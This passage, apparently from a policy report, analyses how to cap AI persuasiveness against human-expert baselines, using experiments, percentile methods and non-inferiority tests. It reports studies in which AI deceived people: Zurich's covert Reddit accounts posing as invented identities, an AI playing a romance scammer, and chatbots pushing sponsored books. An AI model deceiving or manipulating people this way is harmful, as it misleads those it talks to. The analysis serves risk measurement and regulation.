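| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 laypeople | £24 an hour, prizes, bonus per conversation | Four days' notice, 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in a major international competition | £30 an hour, prizes, bonus per conversation | Three weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp |
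| 43 coached debaters | Elite debaters who came back | As for elite debaters | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp |

The best four persuaders in a group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Persuaders also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to AI's. The elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, averaged about £8.50 per conversation. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about and which side to take, so the other groups were arguing the positions the debaters preferred.

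AI's effect, averaged over the three attitude experiments, was about 12.9 percentage points, well above that of every human group. Basing a cap on coached debaters instead of random laypeople would raise it by 5 percentage points, more than doubling it. The order in the middle of the table is less certain because the confidence intervals for canvassers, tournament winners and uncoached debaters overlap heavily. The canvassers, who were paid by far the most per hour, may also just have been less used to typing.

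The figures depend on working conditions as well as on who was tested. Tournament winners beat random laypeople by 2.5 points, but they had twice the hourly pay, larger prizes and a lot of practice, and nobody tested how random laypeople would have done with the same advantages. A rule that named "professional canvassers" without specifying their preparation time would leave much of the baseline undefined.

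### Why AI's lead over the debaters has two values

Hackenburg and colleagues report AI's lead over the elite debaters as 4.6 pp in one analysis and 6.0 pp in another. The debaters' score hardly changes between the two, but the AI score does. The first analysis uses a single AI score for all three attitude experiments, about 12.9 pp, which is 4.6 pp above the debaters' 8.3 pp. The second uses a separate AI score for each experiment and compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, which scored about 14.3 pp and so led by 6.0 pp.

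Under a cap that allowed a margin of 5 pp over elite debaters, the AI would pass on the first analysis and fail on the second. The second is fairer because both sides drew on the same pool of listeners over the same weeks. The first uses more data on AI, which helps if the differences between experiments are mostly chance, and the team found no meaningful variation between them. For the canvassers, who appeared only in the third attitude experiment, a comparison within that experiment would probably shrink AI's 5.9-point lead rather than widen it, because AI seems to have scored below its average there. Whoever writes the cap should choose the analysis before seeing the results.

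### The average, a percentile or the best human

A cap could sit at the average of the chosen group, at a high percentile, or at the level of the best person in it. The choice sounds momentous, but in these experiments it made little difference, because individuals within a group were so alike. The estimated spread between persuaders, once chance was removed, was a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp. If the debaters' abilities follow a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above their average:

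> 8.3 + 1.645 × 0.7 ≈ 9.5 pp

The highest estimate for any individual, a coached debater, was 9.9 pp. AI averaged 13.9 pp in the two experiments that these people took part in. To comply, it would have had to lose 5.6 points under a cap at the debaters' average, 4.4 under one at their 95th percentile and 4.0 under one at the best individual. None of the 318 individual estimates exceeded AI's. (They cover 275 people, because the coached debaters have one estimate from before coaching and one from after.)

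A cap at the level of the best human is hard to set in practice because nobody can tell who the best human is. Each elite debater held about 18 conversations, and listeners vary far more than persuaders do. Suppose the change in attitude varies by 20 points from one listener to the next, which is roughly what the published confidence intervals imply. An average over 18 listeners then has a random error of about 4.7 points, nearly seven times the real spread between persuaders. Even if all 56 debaters were equal at 8.3, the top scorer would typically reach about 19 by chance. A cap set at that raw score would allow every AI system in the study.

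To keep luck from inflating people's scores, Hackenburg and colleagues pulled each score towards the group's average before comparing it with AI's. As a check, they also compared the unadjusted scores, and three of the 318 people beat AI at the 5% significance level. If everyone were only as persuasive as AI, about 16 would do so by chance. The best score also tends to rise as more people take part, even when nobody improves, so a cap tied to it would depend on how many experts the tester hired.

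Percentiles are steadier, but they require a good estimate of the spread, and the 0.7 used for debaters is rough. The debaters' own spread came out as zero, probably because the data could not detect it, so the researchers substituted a figure pooled across groups. They also estimated a 0.09% chance that a new tournament winner would beat AI, which seems to imply a spread of about 2 points among tournament winners. That would put the winners' 95th percentile near 10.7 pp, above the debaters' 95th percentile, even though the debaters have the better average. Using the average avoids this problem. About half the experts would exceed a cap set there, which looks odd for a limit meant to match skilled humans, but on these figures most of those would exceed it by less than a point or two.

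This evidence all comes from 15-minute chats between strangers. Individuals may differ far more in persuasive ability when they build a following or negotiate over months. Linch divides persuasive ability into tiers, from the median human through the median professional to the "peak human", and gives Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion as examples of the peak. Nobody could recruit enough people like that to form a baseline, or get them to hold a thousand conversations.

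### Two percentiles from one Reddit forum

The two best-known attempts to place AI on a percentile scale of persuasiveness used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta". Both attempts used models long out of date, and they matter mainly for how differently they defined a percentile.

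OpenAI ran its version on old forum posts rather than on the live forum. It collected the posts along with persuasive human replies, had models write their own replies, and asked human raters to score each reply from 1 to 5. In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety report published with a new model, put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. The December version of the *o1 system card* (2024), which covered an updated GPT-4o and the final o1 model, put OpenAI's leading models between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for results above the 95th percentile.

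*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an abstract released anonymously by University of Zurich researchers, describes an experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users award "deltas" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked human. For each post, several models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best. Some replies drew only on the post, while others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. The plain replies earned deltas 17% of the time and the personalised ones 18%, compared with 3% for human comments. That put the plain replies at about the 98th percentile of the forum's regular users and the 96th of its experts, and the personalised ones a little higher. A third version, trained on human comments that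 had won deltas, earned them 9% of the time.

Linch reads the gap between OpenAI's 78th percentile and the Zurich 98th as a sign that laboratory tests don't bring out all of a model's persuasive ability. That may be true, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's is the chance that a random AI reply scores higher than a random human reply. The Zurich percentile ranks the AI's average success rate among those of individual people.

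Even an outstanding writer loses many comparisons between single replies. Suppose writers' average quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each writer's replies vary around her own average with a standard deviation of 2. A writer better than 99% of the others has an average 2.33 above the mean. The gap between one of her replies and a random reply by a random writer is therefore 2.33 on average, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. That puts the average gap 2.33 ÷ 3 = 0.78 standard deviations above zero, so on a bell curve her reply wins 78% of the time. She is at the 99th percentile by the Zurich method and the 78th by OpenAI's. A law that barred agents from exceeding "the 95th percentile of humans" would need to specify the method.

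A forum's users are also a low standard to compare with. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports that in a set of the forum's discussions from 2013 to 2015, 91.3% of users had never received a delta. The Zurich team set a higher standard by counting only people with at least 30 comments in a year, and its experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. But even the experts were hobbyists who commented when they felt like it. The team also excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 it had replied to. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rate is too high.

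The trial drew strong criticism when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. The people arguing with the accounts had not consented, and the forum banned AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that one of them had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks had been minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit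 issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that the team later decided not to publish.

The deception affects the percentile as well as the ethics. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the released comments and found that 42.9% claimed some personal or professional identity for their author. An honest human expert can mention a real profession but can't invent an identity to suit the argument, so some of the AI's lead may have come from lying. It is hard to work out how much, because the released comments are not labelled by version. Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the trial more realistic, because people who misuse persuasive AI will lie too. That is a good reason to test what a model can do at its worst, but in a baseline for a lawful agent, the AI and the human experts should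 follow the same rules of honesty.

### Experts outside the experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues say that other groups, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, might do better than the people they tested. The landlord's AI agent should be compared with letting agents, who know the local market and are used to hearing objections to rent increases. A world champion debater probably lacks that experience. In Choi and colleagues' study, human callers were better than AI at collecting overdue loans. They were doing their own job over the phone, although the AI they outperformed was older.

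One finding counts against the idea that warmer experts would have matched the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, and AI was 6.0 percentage points more persuasive than them. But debaters and laypeople were describing their own conversations, so this is weak evidence about someone who has negotiated professionally for twenty years.

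Separate baselines for each trade would be expensive. At a typical 14 minutes each and £140 an hour, the canvassers' 975 attitude conversations come to about £32,000, excluding payments for waiting time and to listeners. One baseline for letting agents as a profession is affordable at that price, but a separate one for every product and cause an AI agent might promote is less so.

Friends and doctors are harder to use as a comparison, because much of their influence comes from a relationship. Suppose a family doctor can shift a patient's view of a treatment by 20 points, largely because the patient has trusted her for ten years. A drug company's agent allowed to be as persuasive as the doctor would have to achieve that shift some other way, perhaps by producing more claims than the patient could check. The doctor also owes the patient a duty of care, while the agent works for the company.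 An agent writing to strangers should therefore be compared with experts writing to strangers. An agent that has chatted with someone daily for a year also has a relationship with that person, but no group in these experiments provides a baseline for it.

### Experts who use AI

Like Hackenburg and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tried to keep their human persuaders from using AI, and told participants they would exclude anyone who did. But many letting agents now draft their messages with a chatbot. If the baseline includes a letting agent who pastes in the model's suggestions, her effect will be close to the model's own, and the cap will rise toward the persuasive power of the system it is supposed to limit. Even light AI assistance would raise the cap somewhat.

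Excluding experts who use AI while persuading keeps the cap meaningful, but it means comparing AI agents with people who work in a way that may be becoming less common. Companies could fairly complain that a rival's AI-assisted salesperson is allowed to be more persuasive than their agent. A workable compromise is to let experts learn from AI beforehand but require them to write every message themselves. The coached debaters worked under roughly those conditions.

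### A baseline that moves

The coaching experiment also shows how far experts might improve by studying the AI that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the 43 returning debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and review their old transcripts, which were marked with how far each listener had moved. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

The returning debaters' messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, or about 1.6 more. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The averages in the table differ by 1.4 points because they come from a different analysis. AI's lead fell by more than the debaters gained, from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, apparently because AI scored about a point lower in the second experiment. Every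 returning debater had the tool, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of extra practice.

Eight hours is a short time to train. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in board games, contact with AI that could beat the best players made humans better, and a generation of canvassers who grew up with these systems might gain more than a point. But the debaters still made only about 5 claims per conversation, while AI made about 37. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, which suggests that much of the remaining gap is beyond what training can close.

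A rule-maker could fix the baseline at its value on a stated date so that the cap doesn't rise with such improvements. This would in effect create an absolute cap derived from human performance. If regulators instead measured the baseline again every few years, AI companies would benefit from well-coached experts, who would raise the cap, so someone else would have to recruit and train them. The baseline could also fall. If firms hand their text conversations to AI, fewer people will reach the 10,000 conversations that a typical canvasser in these experiments had held. The cap would then tighten even though nothing had changed for listeners.

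## Whether the effect holds across topics, audiences and settings

A law capping AI persuasion would have to work for lease renewals, charity appeals and election campaigns, but the best evidence comparing AI with expert humans comes from paid listeners and covers only ten British policies and one charity. The results could change in three ways with a new topic or audience. AI might no longer be ahead of human experts (a change in *sign*), or it might be ahead by a different amount (a change in *size*). The *ranking* of persuaders might also change, so that the AI system that was weakest on housing policy becomes the strongest on vaccines.

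If the sign of the effect holds but its size doesn't, a rule-maker knows that a cap would restrict AI agents everywhere but can't choose a sensible margin. A margin of 5 percentage points might rule out every good system on one topic and none on another. If the ranking doesn't hold, a system that passes on one topic may be far over the limit on the next. A single margin for all agents therefore works only if the size and the ranking also hold, at least roughly. Researchers call such variation *heterogeneity* when it is greater than chance would produce.

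### Ten issues and 49 groups of listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the two British attitude experiments in which AI faced laypeople and debaters. AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, but its lead ranged from 3.0 pp on one to 9.6 pp on another. Under a cap that allowed a margin of 5 pp over these human persuaders, the same AI would have complied on the first issue and been far over the limit on the second.

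Luck explains some of that range. The two experiments included about 6,500 conversations with unrestricted AI and 4,200 with humans, or roughly 650 and 420 for each issue. If the change in attitude again varies by 20 points from one listener to the next, the lead on a single issue has a random error of about:

> 20 × √(1/650 + 1/420) ≈ 1.25 pp

If the true lead were the same on all ten issues, the highest and lowest estimates would typically be about 4 pp apart. They were actually 6.6 pp apart, so some of the variation is probably real. A true standard deviation of about 1.7 pp between issues would account for it. Extreme results are usually partly due to chance, and with that standard deviation the true leads on the two outlying issues would be nearer 4 and 8.5 pp.

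This is rough, but it suggests the topic matters more than the choice of expert. Individual persuaders within a group differed by only about 0.7 percentage points. The debaters also chose the ten issues by voting for those they expected to argue best, so the issues are not a random sample, and AI's lead might be larger on those they avoided.

The researchers divided listeners in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 groups. AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. In the other four, the lead was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps only because those groups were small. The 45 results are weaker evidence than 45 independent confirmations would be, because the groups overlap: each listener is counted once in each of the 14 divisions.

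Only two of the 14 characteristics reliably changed the size of AI's lead. Whether people already agreed mattered much more than how much they already knew about the issue. AI led by 7.0 pp among less knowledgeable listeners (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 pp among more knowledgeable ones (the 75th).

### Why agreement shrinks the lead

AI led by 8.7 pp among listeners at the 25th percentile of prior agreement, who were more opposed than three-quarters of the others, and by 3.7 pp among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect a *ceiling effect*, because a scale that stops at 100 leaves people who already agree little room to move up.

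Suppose an AI persuader closes 25% of the distance between a listener's first rating and 100, while a human expert closes 13%:

| Listener starts at | Room left | AI moves her | Human moves her | Lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| 70 | 30 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Each persuader is equally skilful with both listeners, yet the lead more than halves. These percentages are hypothetical and were chosen to fit the measured leads, so the resemblance isn't evidence. But the example shows that a lack of room for further persuasion could produce the whole difference.

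There is some evidence that leads shrink in this proportional way. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They used no human persuaders, but compared stronger and weaker versions of AI. The average version moved listeners by 9.4 percentage points, or 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move listeners by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. The strongest version's estimated lead was therefore larger among those who initially disagreed (10.9 points, compared with 6.5 overall), but in both cases it was about 1.7 times as effective as the average version.

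A limit on the ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect might therefore suit a mixed audience better than a limit on the difference in points, as long as the human effect is large enough to give a reliable ratio. With a limit in points, a company could lower its AI's measured lead by recruiting test listeners who already agree.

A ceiling may also hide persuasion that matters. Someone who already rates a policy 98 may go from mild approval to being willing to pay higher taxes for it, yet their rating would barely change. More demanding questions would help. Yes-or-no outcomes have ceilings too. If 92% of tenants renew after hearing from a human letting agent, an AI agent can't raise the figure by more than 8 percentage points. A cap that let the AI agent exceed the human rate by 10 points would never restrict the landlord in that market, though it might where tenants had plenty of other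 flats to choose from.

People who agree may also be harder to move because they have already heard the best arguments. That would be a real difference between audiences, which better questions wouldn't remove. The larger lead among less knowledgeable listeners fits this explanation.

Audiences seem to differ less in what kind of argument persuades them. If they differed a lot, an AI should be much more persuasive when it knows about its listener. In the 707-issue experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personal information, including people's own explanations of their views, added only 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A tester may therefore not need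 a separate human baseline for every age group or political party, but does need to control how many listeners agree at the start.

### Why earlier studies found no lead

Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference of almost zero across seven studies with 17,422 participants, but the studies disagreed a lot. *I²*, a measure of that disagreement, was 76%.

Studies get different results partly because they happen to recruit different people and partly because they test different things. I² estimates the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, which here was about three-quarters. It does not show how large those differences are. Suppose real differences contribute 3 units of variance and chance contributes 1, which makes I² 75%. If every study had recruited four times as many people, chance would contribute only a quarter of a unit and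 I² would rise to 92%, even though AI's performance would vary no more than before.

The published confidence interval for the average difference between AI and humans runs from −0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations (SD). If the 12 results in the analysis count about equally, this implies that the true differences have a spread of roughly 0.11 SD. In another setting like those in this older research, AI might then be anywhere from 0.2 SD less persuasive than humans to 0.25 SD more, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain. Differences of that size are large, given that one open conversation about basic income moved Americans by 0.36 SD.

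The researchers tested three possible causes of the variation: the AI model, the topic, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None made a significant difference on its own, but a statistical model that included all three explained 82% of the real variation. AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 SD, and better on health than on politics, by 0.22 SD. Claude 3 models did worse than GPT-4 models, by 0.24 SD.

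Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined model may be overfitted, meaning that it matches the quirks of a few studies and would not predict new ones. This risk is serious because the 12 results cover only seven combinations of language model, topic and format, and the combined model has six adjustable numbers to fit them. All the GPT-3 results came from single messages, and all the Claude results came from conversations. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The combined model also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than its successor GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

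An older and larger review suggests the opposite about the effect of format. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises this analysis, by Huang and Wang, of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI changed behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, such as a newscast, but not in two-way conversation. AI and humans changed attitudes about equally.

Both reviews are poor guides to current systems. Five of Hölbling and colleagues' 12 results used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the search ended in May 2025. Seven compared single pieces of text. An AI that persuades better by writing more than a human can in the same time has little chance to do so when each side supplies one short message. The average of 0.02 SD therefore doesn't contradict the leads that Hackenburg and colleagues measured a year later. But the reviews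 give reason to expect a lead measured in one format to change in another.

Direct tests of whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message give mixed results. In the British experiments on 707 issues, reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking to it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. The British experiments are stronger evidence because they were much larger, but they also used different models and issues.

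### Elections and advertising

AI's persuasive effect can be several times larger on one political question than on another. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached 10 points or more.

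People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who already supported them, as would happen if supporters were already near the top of the scale. Conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about personality. Chatbots also shifted voters' views in experiments during election seasons in Canada and Poland, according to PsyPost, so the effect isn't confined to American politics. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release on Nature Asia, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners weren't told whether they were talking to AI.

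These results measure AI's own effect, not its lead over humans. But human campaigners seem to find the same contests difficult. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman reviewed 40 experiments on contact between campaigns and voters and ran nine new ones. They report in Good Authority that this contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. In a summary for campaigners, they suggest that advocacy groups may get more for their money in primaries and ballot measures. If voters in a presidential race are hard for anyone to persuade, AI's lead in points will probably be small there too, even if AI is much better at persuading than a canvasser.

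Research on television advertising finds similar effects almost everywhere, which might seem to support a single margin. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans. They used the same design for eight months so that differences in method would not explain differences in results. Each week, some people watched a campaign advertisement and others watched one for car insurance. On average, the campaign advertisements changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

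The effects hardly depended on the viewer's party, whether the viewer lived in a battleground state, or whether the advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate. Chance could explain the variation between experiments. Coppock and colleagues suggest that persuasion may look more dependent on circumstances than it is, because researchers use different methods and journals favour striking results. The same could be true of the studies in the AI meta-analysis.

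But when the average effect is under one point, advertisements can differ a lot in relative terms without differing much in points. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) had enough data to detect such differences, with 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The standard deviations below estimate how much the advertisements' true effects varied, after removing variation due to chance.

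| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

An advertisement could easily be 50% better or worse than average, but in the presidential race that was a difference of less than half a point. Strong and weak persuaders differed least where persuasion was hardest, and likewise among listeners who already agreed. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* lists six corrections to the article, none of which changes a conclusion.

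Hewitt and colleagues also found that the advertisement features that predicted strong effects in 2018 did not do so in comparable races in 2020. If what makes an advertisement persuasive changes within two years, the AI system that persuades best on this year's test issues may not be the best on next year's.

### Other media and longer relationships

Everyone in the British experiments communicated only by text. That suits AI agents that write to people, but a human letting agent would often phone the tenant or show them the flat. If human experts are more persuasive in their preferred medium, a text-only baseline understates how persuasive they can be.

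Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in speech or in person, where rapport and standing may count for more, but they also cite evidence that the difference may be modest. One large study found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another found that skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. The study in which AI callers collected less overdue debt than human callers changed the medium, the task and the stakes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

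*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Some talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while others watched a human-made campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The videos were at least as persuasive as the chatbot, with a difference close to zero. This is probably because the chatbot wrote so little, a median of 281 words per conversation. In the 2026 experiments, AI averaged 294 words in a single reply, and it lost its advantage over humans when the researchers restricted it to human length and speed. Short test chats might therefore suggest that an agent was at human level when longer ones would show that it exceeded it.

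Shopping produces some of the largest effects, but the best recent study didn't compare the AI with human salespeople. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. The figure was 61.2% when the chatbot tried to sell the sponsored books, and still 55.5% when people also had a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels.

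The choice mattered little to most participants, since only about a third kept their book when they could have a dollar instead. A good bookseller might also steer most customers toward one unfamiliar title over another, so the 61.2% doesn't show that the AI was more persuasive than a human expert. It does suggest that a margin suited to political attitudes would be far too small for choices like this one. If a bookseller got 45% of customers to choose a sponsored title, the AI's lead would be 16.2 pp, more than three times a 5 pp margin. Salvi and colleagues tested five leading models and found no significant differences between them in any version of the experiment, so the models' ranking may matter little here.

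Most of these experiments involved a single conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could take over the work of romance scammers, who spend weeks winning trust before asking for money. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%, and participants also reported trusting the AI more.

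That is roughly ten people compared with four. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the true difference could be anything from a couple of percentage points to more than 50. The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, and the humans were trained stand-ins, not professional scammers. Gressel and colleagues required participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day on the conversations, a requirement no real stranger could impose. The result is a reason to test long relationships properly, but it doesn't provide a margin for them.

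However, it counts against the idea that AI leads only where facts matter most. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that AI may be best at reasoned argument and weaker where persuasion depends on emotion or personal connection. But participants described Gressel and colleagues' AI as a good listener, and AI's lead over canvassers was also large in fundraising for children. AI's advantage probably varies with the subject, but not in a way that makes humans reliably better at emotional appeals.

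Some audiences should be studied separately. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults fluent in English, and Hölbling and colleagues' participants came mainly from English-speaking countries, so their results don't provide a human baseline for an agent that sells games to children or writes in Bengali. Even a correct baseline for children might be the wrong limit, since most parents wouldn't want an agent to be as persuasive as the best toy salesperson.

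### One margin on an easy and a hard topic

Suppose a law allows an AI agent's persuasive effect to exceed that of human experts by up to 5 percentage points, and a company tests one agent on two topics, a ballot question that few voters have thought about and the choice of president. The figures are invented, but the AI's effects are broadly in line with those in the American election experiments. For simplicity, the agent is 1.9 times as effective as the experts on both topics, which is about AI's advantage over canvassers in the British attitude experiments.

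| | Ballot question | Presidential choice |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts' effect | 10 pp | 1.5 pp |
| AI agent's effect | 19 pp | 2.9 pp |
| AI's lead | 9 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Highest effect the law allows | 15 pp | 6.5 pp |
| That limit as a multiple of the human effect | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Result | 4 pp over the limit | 3.6 pp under it |

The law bans the agent from the ballot campaign but allows it in the presidential campaign, where it could become more than twice as persuasive and still comply. Lowering the margin to 1 percentage point would ban it from both, but would also limit AI on the ballot question to 1.1 times the human effect, and most tests would be too noisy to detect a difference that small.

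Averaging the topics doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how many test conversations are about each one. The agent fails with an average lead of 5.2 percentage points if the conversations are split evenly between the two topics, but passes with a lead of 3.9 points if two-thirds are about the presidency.

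## Setting the limit and testing a system against it

Since an average can hide a failure, a test has to be able to judge a single topic. Let *D* be an AI agent's persuasive effect on that topic minus the human experts' effect, and let *m* be the margin. Nobody can observe the true value of D. A tester gets an estimate with a confidence interval around it, and the law has to state which number counts. The cautious choice is the top of the interval:

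> The system passes if the upper confidence limit of *D* is below *m*.

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and an agent's measured lead is 1, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The agent fails because its true lead could be above 2. Under this rule, the company has to show that its agent complies. If the regulator instead had to show that the agent didn't comply, the same agent would pass.

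Drug regulators already use this kind of test. In a *non-inferiority* trial, a company shows that its new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025, draft for consultation) extends the method to safety, where the company shows that the drug does not raise a risk by more than an acceptable amount. A cap would similarly treat persuasive power beyond the experts' as a risk to be kept within an acceptable limit.

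### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a company holds 50 conversations with its agent and 50 with human experts, and the agent leads by 5 pp. If the change in attitude has a standard deviation of 20 points across listeners, the confidence interval for the lead runs from about −3 to 13 pp. Because the interval includes zero, the agent would pass under a law that required only "no significant difference". An agent with a true lead of 5 pp would pass such a test about three times in four. Significant differences are less likely in smaller studies, so such a law would give companies a reason to test as little as possible. Under the pass rule, this agent fails because the upper end of the interval, 13 pp, is far above any sensible margin.

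Very large studies have the opposite problem, because a system can fail over a trivial lead on human experts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an effect to be statistically significant even if it is far too small to matter. If the test allows a margin, a system with a trivial lead passes however large the study is.

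Although the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference near zero, its interval reached 0.093 standard deviations, so the test result would depend on the margin. The average system in that older research would pass with a margin of 0.1 and fail with one of 0.05. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, advises researchers to declare the margin before the experiment and then check the interval against it.

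### The rule applied to published results

| Comparison | Estimate of D | 95% interval | m = 2 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI against coached debaters | 4.1 pp | 2.5 to 5.7 | Fails | Fails |
| Slowed-down AI against coached debaters | 0.0 pp | −1.7 to 1.6 | Passes | Fails |
| Slowed-down AI against canvassers (rough) | 1.7 pp | −0.4 to 3.8 | Fails | Fails |

The first two rows come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested the AI both unrestricted and held to roughly a debater's speed and message length. The unrestricted AI is clearly over a 2 pp limit, since even the bottom of its interval is above 2 pp. The restricted AI has an estimated lead of zero, but it fails a 1 pp limit because the experiment was too small to rule out a lead of 1.6 pp.

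More conversations could settle that, so companies would want to test again after a failure. A law would have to limit retesting. If a system's true lead is exactly equal to the margin, it has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test with a 95% interval, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of twenty. Companies should have to register every test beforehand and combine the new conversations with those from earlier tests.

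Nobody compared the slowed-down AI with canvassers, so the third row is an estimate. The unrestricted AI beat canvassers by 5.9 pp and it beat the slowed-down AI by 4.2 pp, so the slowed-down AI's estimated lead over canvassers is 1.7 pp. The interval is calculated as if those two leads were independent, which is only roughly true. The slowed-down AI equalled the coached debaters, so comparing them with canvassers gives a second estimate of its lead, 2.8 pp (9.7 minus 6.9). On either estimate, a system that complies with a cap based on coached debaters would probably exceed the canvassers' level and would fail a test against them at 2 pp.

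### Choosing the margin

A margin should be the largest lead that doesn't matter to the people affected. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on the design of medical trials, suggests asking expert clinicians and patients for the smallest difference they consider important. For the landlord's AI agent, a margin of 2 percentage points would allow up to 20 more signatures per thousand tenants than a human letting agent would get. Tenants and landlords can sensibly debate whether 20 is too many.

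Most people would find a 2-percentage-point margin on an attitude scale much harder to interpret than a number of people converted, but a rule-maker can estimate one from the other. In the British experiments, AI moved attitudes roughly 5.6 percentage points more than the human persuaders did, and converted 16.5 more of every hundred listeners who had started out opposed. If the two measures rise in proportion, a 2-point margin would allow AI to convert about six more of every hundred opponents than human persuaders do.

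An AI company might ask for a wide margin because a narrow one costs too much to test, an argument the European Medicines Agency rejects for drugs. When no feasible trial could rule out a difference that matters, the agency's draft advises drug companies to admit this rather than pick an "arbitrary achievable margin".

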